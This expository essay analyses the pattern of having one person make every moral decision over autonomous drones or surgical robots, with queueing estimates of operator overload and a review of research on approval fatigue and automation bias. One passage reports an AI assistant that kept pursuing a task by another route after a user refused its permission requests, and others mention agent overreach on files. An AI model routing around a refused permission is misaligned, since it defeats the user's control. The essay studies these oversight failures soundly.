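# Overload and Misplaced Blame When a Person Has the Final Moral Decision Over an Autonomous System

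## Why a person is given the final moral decision

When an organisation gives a task to an autonomous system, it often keeps one person responsible for every moral decision in that task. The person watches the system work, steps in to make any moral decision that comes up, and answers for it afterwards. Versions of this arrangement appear in discussions of military drones, hospital triage and self-driving cars. Much of the work to describe it precisely comes from research on human-agent teaming, the study of how people share tasks with autonomous software and robots.

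Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, discuss surveillance drones that fly themselves and search an area for someone who behaves suspiciously or fits a description. They treat the search itself as needing no moral decision, so the drones do it alone. A moral decision is needed when a drone is about to profile a person (classify them by appearance and movement) or warn them. Profiling intrudes on the person's privacy, but leaving them alone may endanger somebody else. A mistake can mean missing a shoplifter or a terrorist attack, or forcefully warning an innocent person. An operator therefore follows the drones' data streams and announced intentions, and has to step in whenever a drone is about to profile or warn someone. The operator has very little time to do this if the person on the ground is about to attack somebody.

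An agent, or machine, is a software or robotic system that carries out part of a task by itself, as these drones do. A moral decision is one with a right-or-wrong dimension, such as who gets the last intensive-care bed. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, define it more broadly as any decision that affects human values, including decisions not to act or to leave the matter to someone else. By that definition, an operator who sees a drone begin to profile somebody and chooses to let it continue has also made a moral decision.

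Someone must notice that a moral decision is needed before anyone can make it. Moral supervision means watching a task for such decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues, drawing on a psychological model of ethical reasoning, divide it into recognising the situation, identifying what is morally at stake, and judging whether the stakes are high enough to call for moral deliberation. They distinguish it from ordinary work supervision, which means monitoring the task for anything that requires intervention.

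An artificial moral agent is an agent with some moral competence. It is partial if it can only support a person, for instance by explaining what is at stake, and full if it can decide alone. The authors thought most AI systems in 2020 were neither, and doubted that anyone would build a full one soon, if ever. They therefore treated moral decision-making as work for a team, and described ways of dividing it as team design patterns. These are reusable descriptions of who does what in a human-agent team, so the same pattern can apply to a drone unit and an operating theatre. Each pattern fits into a single table with its name, a short description, a diagram, the requirements on people and machines, and the likely advantages and disadvantages.

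### Reasons for having a person decide

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper from the same research group, gives the usual reasons for having a person make the final decision and answer for it: artificial agents have no legal position, people typically regard weighing moral values as a human competence, and someone has to be accountable if the team falls short of moral standards.

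The machine's lack of legal standing is the easiest reason to document. In the United States, Idaho passed a law denying AI systems legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. Both articles argue that the laws are premature, but neither suggests that a machine can be held responsible for anything today. One motive for the laws, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, is a worry among lawmakers and legal experts that companies could use a machine's personhood to evade responsibility for what their systems do. Because the machine has no standing, a person or an organisation must answer for the harm, but this does not establish which one and gives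 no particular reason to pick the operator.

Drafts on the law of war also place no responsibility on machines, but they define the human role more broadly. A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons provisionally agreed, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The draft spreads human tasks across a whole chain of command, asking states to limit the duration and area of an operation, test the systems, train personnel and provide interfaces that operators can understand. It is not yet binding. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as a United Nations transcript records, but in November a conference in Geneva agreed only to work on a possible accord for two more years, according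 to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The claim that moral judgement is a human competence is less well supported than its frequency suggests. In their 2020 framework, van der Waa and colleagues credit people with an "(assumed) innate ability" to supervise and decide morally, where "assumed" is their own word. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, gives a fuller argument. A commander has to ask whether the civilian harm expected from an attack would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula can settle this, so somebody must judge, and the law develops as people argue over such judgements. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) adds that following a rule has moral value only for someone who could have chosen to break it, and that nobody is likely to want weapons that are free to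 break the laws of war. This argument would still hold if machines improved greatly, because it rests on what moral agency is rather than on the limits of current software. But it doesn't show that a tired person watching a dozen video feeds will judge well.

In practice, the most important reason is answerability. Van der Waa and colleagues, in their other case, a surgical robot, argue that it must be possible to hold someone responsible when an operation fails. Otherwise there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Naming a person as the final decision-maker seems to close this gap.

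These reasons do not all support the same arrangement. The machine's lack of legal standing and the need for answerability are reasons to have a person who is answerable for the decision. Only the argument from competence is a reason to have a person make the decision, and that argument holds only if the person is in a position to do so. An organisation could meet the demand for answerability by having somebody sign off on whatever the machine proposes, but that person's competence would then not affect the outcome.

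### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control is meant to rule out that kind of empty role. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) requires that a system respond to human moral reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understands them. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Critics feared that robots would fail to tell civilians from combatants and that nobody would answer for war crimes, and they objected in principle to leaving life and death to a machine. In 2013 the advocacy group Article 36 called for such control over every individual attack. It wanted operators to have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, to start the attack by a positive action, and to be accountable for the outcome. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute,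 pointed out that the phrase then spread without the words "over individual attacks", and it became unclear what the human was supposed to control. The word "meaningful" still excludes some roles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a person whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. This person is "in the loop" but controls nothing that matters. Some critics think the concept contradicts itself. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them until they satisfy a demand for control, and proposes that the military speak of command instead.

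Designers of human-agent teams treat meaningful human control as a rule for dividing labour. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, people make all the moral decisions, although a machine may carry out a decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo that hits its target does only that. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of acoustic signature, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat, because these machines have some room to interpret their orders. The drones raise the same difficulty. An operator whose standing order is to warn anyone who climbs a particular fence has made most of the decision beforehand, but an order to warn anyone who looks suspicious leaves much of the decision to the drone's software.

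### The human moral decision maker pattern

The simplest design that follows the rule is what van der Waa and colleagues call the human moral decision maker. The agent performs the main task autonomously. The person supervises the work to know what is going on, and also supervises it morally, to notice when a moral decision is needed. When they see that one is needed, they halt the agent and make the decision, and then the agent resumes its work. The person carries the whole load in this design, whereas the other patterns in the paper give part of it to a machine with some moral competence.

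In this pattern, the person must predict morally sensitive decisions in time and sufficiently understand their moral implications, and the agent must be able to halt and resume its work at any moment.

The operator has to predict moral trouble rather than notice it afterwards, because once a drone has profiled somebody, that person has already lost privacy. To predict it, the operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing what each drone is doing and what it is likely to do next. Somebody who watched only for moral trouble would lack that awareness, so the pattern gives the same person both work supervision and moral supervision.

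The requirement on the agent is probably modest for a drone circling over a quiet square, but it is harder to meet in surgery. Van der Waa and colleagues observe that stopping a bleeding demands fast decisions, and they assume that passing a decision to the surgeon takes more time than leaving it with the robot. A robot that stops partway through such a step and waits may harm the patient. A drone that waits may also allow harm if the person below is about to attack someone. In such tasks, halting is itself a morally loaded option, and the requirement may be impossible to meet in the sense that the pattern needs.

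The table lists two advantages. The person is responsible for any moral decision "made or missed", and the agents need no moral competence. An organisation can therefore use the machines it already has, without waiting for anyone to solve machine ethics, and it knows in advance who will be held responsible for the result.

It also lists two disadvantages. The first is that the person may suffer from cognitive overload or underload. An overloaded operator faces more demands on attention and judgement than they can meet in the time available, so they lose situation awareness and decide badly. As the number of drones grows, the team profiles and warns too often or too seldom. An underloaded operator has so little to do that they become distracted or drowsy and miss the moment to decide. The drone then carries on with the task without waiting, so the decision falls by default to the drone, the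 only member of the team with no moral competence.

The second disadvantage is that the person may become an "ethical scapegoat" if somebody applies the pattern wrongly. Van der Waa and colleagues do not define wrong application, but van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving the human an impossible task, one for which the person has too little time or information. Their example is a self-driving car that suddenly passes full control to the driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver never really had control but takes the blame for a fault in the design, a position known as a moral crumple zone. Together with the requirements, this warning suggests that somebody applies the pattern wrongly when the person cannot in fact foresee, understand and stop what the agent is about to do, but the organisation still holds them responsible.

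The advantages and the dangers both arise because the person has all of the responsibility and the agent has no moral competence. An agent without moral competence is cheap to obtain, but it cannot warn the operator that a moral decision is coming, so the operator has to watch everything. Because the operator has all of the responsibility, everyone knows who must answer for a mistake, even when the operator had forty drones to watch and missed one. An organisation can assign responsibility in a job description, but it cannot ensure in the same way that the operator is able to foresee a drone's next move, which depends on the number of drones, the interface, the time of night and much else.

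All of this is design analysis, and van der Waa and colleagues report no experiment on the human moral decision maker pattern or any of the others. They introduce team design patterns as a way to capture "reusable, and proven solutions" but leave evaluation to future research. They also note that a pattern does not define responsibility in a legal sense, so a court could assign responsibility for a missed decision differently than the table does. Their claims about overload and scapegoating are plausible but fairly unspecific predictions. They say that operators will lose the necessary understanding as the number of drones increases, but they give no figure for how many drones are too many.

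## How supervising an autonomous system overloads a person

An operator who has the final moral decision over a group of drones must watch them, notice when one is about to do something morally sensitive, work out what is happening there, decide, and intervene before the drone acts. A delay in any step leaves less time for the steps after it.

### From watching to intervening

Watching an autonomous system is difficult because a person can think hard about only one problem at a time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising simulated drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out that people can switch quickly between tasks, but tasks that need complex thought still form a queue. In the human moral decision maker pattern, this queue contains ordinary work, such as route changes and sensor faults, as well as moral decisions.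 While the operator plans a new route for one drone, nobody is watching the others.

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. An operator with the right video feed on the screen may see that a drone has slowed down over a bus stop and still not realise that it is about to profile somebody waiting there. The drone gives no warning because it has no moral competence. Van der Waa and colleagues also consider a design that frees the person from ordinary supervision, but they concede that moral supervision alone may be just as tiring as doing both.

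An operator who has noticed the problem still needs time to find out what the drone has seen so far, who the person is and what the standing orders say. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, call this a switching cost, and note that a robot's performance may keep declining while the operator catches up. Cummings and Mitchell tried to separate this time from the rest of the handling time but could not, because mouse clicks show when an operator turns to a drone but not when they understand its situation.

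Decisions tend to get worse as time runs short. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research on decisions under time pressure. People in a hurry concentrate on the most conspicuous cues, settle for less evidence and tend to stay with their first choice. An operator might see a man running out of a shop and not notice the bus he is trying to catch. Experts often have rules of thumb that work well under pressure, so the effect depends partly on experience. The review covers decisions in general, but the paper also concludes that meaningful human control over moral decisions depends on how much time the person has to make an informed judgement, as well as on who decides.

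Finally, the operator's command has to take effect in time to stop the action. Even a timely command may not stop the agent from reaching the same end by another route. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, one interviewee refused several permission requests, and the assistant then continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary they had tried to set.

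If any of these steps takes too long, the decision falls to the drone by default. It profiles the person at the bus stop or flies on, depending on a threshold an engineer set beforehand. The drone acts as if somebody had weighed this person's privacy against the safety of the people nearby, though nobody has. Van der Waa and colleagues describe this as the agent making the missed decision "implicitly".

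One version of the software that Cummings and Mitchell tested explicitly treated inaction as consent. The software announced that it was about to arm or fire a simulated drone's weapon, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto the action. The drone would fire whether the operator approved of the strike or was busy with another drone, and nobody could tell these cases apart from a record of vetoes. A designer can make the drone wait for permission instead, but then a missed decision has the same effect as a decision to wait.

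### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Crandall and colleagues calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best performance. The estimate is:

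fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the person can attend to three other robots in the meantime, which makes four. An earlier formula by Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divides the sum of the two times by the attention time and gives the same result. The estimate is an upper limit and applies only to identical robots that work independently, so it does not cover drones that follow the same suspect.

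The formula also treats interaction time as fixed. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide this time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling that robot's situation, solving the problem and giving the command. They expect choosing to take longer as the number of robots grows, and recalling to take longer when the robots' situations vary more. Adding a robot may therefore make all the others slower to handle.

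Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first estimated it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These estimates were much longer than the times they saw in actual use, partly because users watched the robots and redirected them before they ran into trouble. A person watching a robot is not neglecting it, even if it is working by itself, and cannot give that attention to another robot.

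Moral supervision shortens neglect time for the same reason. A drone that can search an area for half an hour without help has a neglect time of half an hour if it is judged only on how well it searches. If it is also judged on whether it treats people properly, its performance can become unacceptable the moment it profiles the wrong person. The operator does not know when that will happen, so they can never look away for longer than it takes such a decision to arise and pass.

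The difference can be large. Suppose each drone raises two moral decisions an hour, and each decision takes the operator 90 seconds. A drone then needs 1.5 minutes of attention in every 30 and can run without the operator for the other 28.5. The formula gives 28.5 / 1.5 + 1, or 20 drones.

This figure assumes that something alerts the operator to each decision. Without alerts, the operator has to keep checking whether a drone needs one. If they check each drone for 15 seconds every two and a half minutes, that takes up 10% of their time per drone. Deciding takes up another 5%, for a total of 15%. Olsen and Goodrich call this share of a person's time a robot's attention demand, and fan-out is one divided by it. One divided by 0.15 is a little under seven, so the limit drops from twenty drones to six.

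Even with perfect alerts, twenty drones would be far too many, because moral decisions do not arrive at regular intervals. The simplest model of one person serving a queue, called M/M/1, assumes that decisions arrive at random and that handling times vary randomly around an average. Suppose the numbers stay the same, the operator takes decisions in order of arrival, and each decision has a five-minute deadline.

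| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean time until a decision is complete | Decisions that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 19% |
| 18 | 90% | 15 minutes | 72% |

The operator can complete 40 decisions an hour, and *n* drones require 2*n* decisions an hour. The mean time to complete a decision, in hours, is 1 / (40 − 2*n*). The share of decisions that miss a deadline of *t* hours is e^(−(40 − 2*n*)*t*). With ten drones, the mean is three minutes, and the share that miss a five-minute deadline is e^(−20/12), or about 19%.

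All of this lateness comes from random variation. If 18 drones together needed a decision exactly every 100 seconds, and each decision took exactly 90 seconds, none would be late. An organisation that plans from averages would therefore conclude that one operator can manage 18 drones with time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In the example, an operator with 14 drones is busy 70% of the time, and about 37% of decisions are already late.

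Adding drones can reduce the number of moral decisions that a person makes in time. In the model, the operator makes about 16 timely decisions an hour with ten drones but only about ten with 18 drones, because much of their effort goes into decisions whose deadline has already passed. A sensible operator would skip expired decisions and do somewhat better.

In another respect the model is too optimistic, since it assumes that the operator learns of every decision the moment it arises. Suppose an operator with ten drones never notices a quarter of the decisions. The queue gets shorter, and the mean time to completion falls from 3 minutes to 2.4. A manager who looked only at response times would think that the operator had improved, but the share of decisions that the operator misses or makes too late rises from 19% to about 34%.

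Cummings and Mitchell's measurements suggest that most of the difficulty comes from problems the operator hasn't noticed. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They had to respond to seven unexpected changes of plan in one half-hour session and thirteen in another. Operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve a drone's problem once they had turned to it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue behind another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised they needed attention. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

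When the researchers added the waiting times to the interaction time in the fan-out formula, the estimated number of drones one person could control fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the operators' software. The smallest drop, 36%, came with the version that fired automatically unless the operator used the 30-second veto, so even operators with very little to do by hand lost track of their drones.

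Another version, meant to relieve overload, warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder session, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they no longer controlled their four drones effectively.

Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They calculated the reduced capacities rather than measuring them, because every operator supervised four drones. The operators had to judge whether each strike was appropriate, but the experiment measured delays, not the quality of those judgements. It is evidence about workload in a task that would involve moral decisions in real life.

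### Too little to do

One drone per operator would be best under the queueing model. The operator would be busy 5% of the time, and only about 4% of decisions would come too late. But the model assumes that a person is as alert three hours after the last decision as a minute after it. Cummings and Mitchell note that a high workload can reduce situation awareness, but so can a low one, because people become bored and complacent.

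Psychologists call the decline of attention during long monitoring the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, summarises research showing that people detect a rare signal less well as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. An operator on a quiet night shift is in this position. Their task is probably harder than watching for a light or a tone, because nobody can tell them beforehand what a morally sensitive situation will look like.

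Underload also gradually erodes the operator's skills, an effect the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. An operator who steps in several times a day gets regular practice at weighing privacy against safety. If the drones improve until a person has to step in only twice a year, those two cases are likely to be unusual, and the operator will face them with almost no recent practice.

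Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to AI agents and argue that oversight weakens the abilities it requires. Theirs is a position paper rather than an experiment, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI in their own work, such as writing essays or code. That research supports the claim that unused skills decline, but it does not measure how quickly a supervisor's moral judgement would decline.

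A driver who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car has the same problem but much less time. After a long stretch with nothing to do, the driver may not have been attending to the road, so regaining situation awareness can take all the time available.

The same person can face both dangers in a single shift. An operator may have three quiet hours, and then two drones need a decision in the same minute. Their average workload would look moderate, although it was never moderate at any point. Organisations therefore cannot find a safe level just by choosing a number between too few drones and too many. More drones would keep the operator occupied during the quiet hours but make the peaks worse. More automation would reduce the peaks but leave even less to do in between.

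### People who supervise AI agents

Several studies from 2026 examine office workers, programmers and scientists who supervise AI agents, here meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. They are about workload and attention in general. Simulations of hospital triage and firefighting are closer to moral decisions, but the studies of AI agents describe supervision as people now do it in their jobs.

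The largest study is a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by researchers at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-reported productivity was higher among people who used up to three AI tools and fell sharply among those who used four or more. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this kind of fatigue, and those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

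All these figures come from workers' self-reports at one point in time. People in demanding jobs may supervise more AI and also be more tired for other reasons, so the survey does not show that oversight causes the fatigue. The survey does fit the queueing example in one respect. Julie Bedard, who co-wrote the study, told Rogelberg that people felt there were "too many decisions to make" and that things were moving too fast for them to process.

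Many agents ask for permission before they act, which should make their actions easier to notice, but the requests can become so frequent that people stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues and others call this approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with users' files. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request lacked information the user needed, such as what a command would do to the files. The reports cover only problems, so they cannot be used to estimate how often approval works well.

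In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), software asked people about individual actions, and they approved about 40% of those that overstepped the agent's remit, though this could reflect misunderstanding as much as habit. *Let the Agent Do It* likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and does not necessarily mean that users trust the agent more. An organisation that took a long run of approvals as proof of an agent's reliability could be mistaking staff fatigue for good performance by the agent.

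These findings bear on one obvious remedy for the drone operator's missed moral decisions, which is to have the drones ask more often. If a drone asked before profiling anyone, the operator would learn of every decision in time, but most requests would concern harmless cases, and the operator might soon approve them without looking. A request that read only "classify person?" would also leave out what the operator most needs to know, such as whether the person is a child or why the software picked them out.

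People may also respond to a lighter workload by taking on more agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool that helps programmers keep track of several coding agents at once. With the tool, participants completed more work in less time and ran 3.25 agents in parallel on average, about one more than without it. Their sense of control over the agents did not rise significantly. Most had little experience of working with several agents, and programmers can usually correct a mistake later, so the figure is weak evidence of how many drones a person could safely supervise. But the result suggests that a better interface will not reduce an operator's workload for long if the organisation responds by adding drones.

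A human supervisor can still contribute something the agents lack. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three scientific experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. The other agents caught many of the rest, so the person did not necessarily overlook them. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person often found problems that required scientific judgement, particularly by looking at graphs of the results. This division of labour worked because either the person or an agent could recognise each kind of error. In the human moral decision maker pattern, no agent can recognise a moral error, so any moral error the person misses goes uncorrected.

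How closely people watch also depends on what they think is at stake. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said that their attention often drifted while the agent worked, and that under time pressure they cared more about finishing than about understanding how the agent had reached its result. Some did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking. But participants said they checked more carefully when the stakes seemed high, which is some reason to expect better supervision of a drone that may use force than of a program that sorts files. The operator must already have recognised that the stakes are high, however, and a drone about to profile an innocent person may look just like one on a routine search.

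## The moral work that the machine leaves to the person

An operator who notices a moral decision in time still has to make it well. Van der Waa and colleagues describe a surgical robot that meets a complication during an operation. Repairing it would reduce the patient's quality of life so much that it would go against his stated wishes. Suppose the operation is on the brain, and the patient told his surgeon that he would rather die sooner than lose his speech. The repair would probably save his life but would probably leave him unable to speak. The case is hypothetical, since surgical robots in 2020 moved only as a surgeon directed them.

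### What a moral decision requires

The surgeon has to recognise that the repair is a moral matter, know which values are at stake, weigh them against each other, and explain her choice. A robot with no moral competence helps with none of this, although it may operate very well.

The moral problem is hard to recognize because the robot handles the complication as a technical fault. If it gives an alert at all, the alert looks the same as for any other bleeding vessel. The surgeon has to connect this repair with a conversation about speech weeks earlier, perhaps with a colleague.

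The patient's welfare conflicts with his autonomy, meaning his right to decide about his own life. To see how these values apply, the surgeon needs to know what the patient said and how likely the repair is to damage his speech. The robot's software may contain an estimate of that risk but have no rule for displaying it, because the estimate isn't needed to stop the bleeding.

The surgeon needs more than survival odds to weigh the two values. When the patient spoke of a shorter life, he may have imagined losing a few years in old age, not dying that afternoon. She has to judge whether his wish covers this case, and she can't ask him. Afterwards she has to explain to him or his family why she went ahead or stopped. To do that, she needs to know the alternatives, including any the robot's software had ruled out.

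Van der Waa and colleagues give the robot in their example some moral competence. When the doctor interrupts to make the repair, the robot repeats the patient's decision and explains how each option would affect his quality of life, so that the doctor does not act on instinct. If the robot lacked this competence, the doctor would have to remember the patient's decision herself, and her instinct would probably be to repair the damage.

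Failures at the separate steps add up. If a surgeon succeeded nine times in ten at each of three steps (recognising such cases, identifying the right values and weighing them well), and the failures were independent, she would get all three right only about 73% of the time.

### Whether people have these competences

The human moral decision maker pattern assumes that the person can do all this. Professional rules help less than one might expect. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The law requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, but these principles offer little guidance when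 the soldiers don't know who is in the building. Although all soldiers learn the principles in basic training, such dilemmas remain difficult even for the most experienced.

The surgeon is in a similar position. Her professional code requires her to protect the patient's welfare and to respect his decisions, and the complication makes these duties conflict. Van der Waa and colleagues note that surgeons also differ in their values and in what they consider best practice, so the patient's speech may depend on which surgeon operates.

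Moral decisions can also take time. In *When I Choose for You*, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska had 20 people choose between two answers to each of 42 dilemmas on behalf of someone sitting beside them. The participants took longer over life-and-death dilemmas than over dilemmas between truth and compassion. Their choices also varied much more from one dilemma to another than from one person to another, which suggests that the details of a case matter a great deal. This was a small pilot study with no machine and no real consequences. Still, a surgeon with a bleeding patient has less time than the participants had, and her decision in an earlier case may be a poor guide to this one.

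Van Diggelen and colleagues propose measuring a decision-maker's "moral ability", meaning whether the person had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well. On this view, a good surgeon can temporarily lack moral ability if a robot calls her in too late.

### Keeping machines out of moral decisions

Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that only people should make moral decisions. They argue that machines without a model of morality lack the evolutionary background and the capacity to appreciate what a decision means emotionally for the people it affects. They would let machines carry out decisions that people have already made, but not act autonomously in any way that influences a decision's outcome. They also require that people have enough time and information to do their task.

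The ban on influence is much stricter than the ban on making decisions. The robot may carry out a repair that the surgeon orders, but if it repairs the damage on its own initiative, it has made the decision. If it displays three ways of making the repair and no option to stop, the surgeon still decides, but the display has influenced her. Taken literally, the ban on influence would seem to forbid even the decision support that the same authors recommend, in which software compares courses of action or predicts risks. They could reply that such software works jointly with a person and not autonomously, but the software still selects what the person sees.

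A deeper problem is that the robot's routine choices can limit the surgeon's moral decision. Suppose that at the start of the operation the robot can reach the tumour by two medically acceptable routes and takes the quicker one. An hour later it meets the complication. From the other route, the surgeon could have made a slower repair that spared the patient's speech, but now she can only make the damaging repair or let him die. She still makes the moral decision, as the rule requires, but the robot has already removed the best option.

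The robot's choice of route was arguably a moral decision under van Diggelen and colleagues' definition, which includes decisions that affect human values only "further down the decision chain". Their example is software that classifies contacts as friendly or hostile and so leads people to use force later. If the choice of route counts, the surgeon has to supervise every step that might close off an option, which leaves the robot little autonomy. Otherwise, she is responsible for a choice between whatever options the robot has left her.

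Van der Waa and colleagues' threshold for moral deliberation offers a partial solution, since most of a robot's choices would fall below it. But somebody has to judge which choices fall below it, and the stakes were not yet visible when the robot chose the route.

The surgeon could also set limits in advance, for instance by forbidding any route from which a repair would endanger speech. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control. It gives people more time to think, but they have less accurate information about the situation that will arise. The patient's own wish is also based on this less accurate information.

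Moral and non-moral decisions are easier to separate in simple settings. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that fires at incoming missiles by itself. Navies use this mode only in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Few of its choices there can take a morally important option away from anyone. The separation is harder in a brain operation or a drone flight over a city square. In such settings, the condition that the human's task must not be impossible should require an acceptable option as well as time and information, because a surgeon with no acceptable option left cannot do what the organisation holds her responsible for, even if she has the other two.

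### How machine advice changes moral choices

Even a robot without moral competence will often propose a next step, and "repair the vessel" is in effect moral advice if the patient would not have wanted the repair. People who work with machines may follow such proposals too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked a machine's suggestions in an annotation task and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Overruling a surgical robot takes considerable effort, since the surgeon has to halt it, find out what it has done and take over.

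It is less clear how strongly automation bias affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the studies that did not find it gave experts tasks in their own field. Several of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and had reason to finish quickly.

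Most research on moral advice uses dilemmas without an agreed answer, so researchers cannot count mistakes, but they can measure how much the advice changes people's judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, either with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table gives the share of participants who then thought it right to push the stranger.

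| Adviser | Argument | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice shifted participants' judgments by 43 to 59 percentage points, and neither adding an argument nor changing the adviser altered this significantly. Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a dilemma, then find reasons for having followed it. A bare proposal from a surgical robot might therefore sway the surgeon as much as a reasoned one. But the participants were members of the public judging a famous dilemma in a five-minute survey, and a surgeon who has treated the patient for months may have firmer views.

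*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports a different result for advice without reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Before answering, some heard recordings presented as an AI system, and others heard a group of actors who all gave the same answer. The supposed AI swayed people about as much as the actors when it gave reasons, and significantly less when it gave only answers. In interviews, some people who had heard only answers dismissed the system as soulless or badly trained. The paper is inconsistent about which answers the advice favored, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

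In the actors' group, 56% of the answers participants gave aloud differed from what they wrote on a private form. With the reasoning AI, under 3% did. People apparently felt little need to pretend to agree with a machine, so those who followed it had probably changed their minds. A hospital could counter group pressure by asking the surgeon for her view in private, but this would not undo a robot's influence on what she thinks.

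*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary problems. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read advice written by the language model GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than those who read altruistic advice. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

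In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to someone with idle teammates. Its later moral advice persuaded them just as much as it persuaded people whose chatbot had been helpful throughout. A third study found that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons could make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough. Someone who checked a robot's proposals this way would catch a ridiculous one but not a competent repair that the patient had refused.

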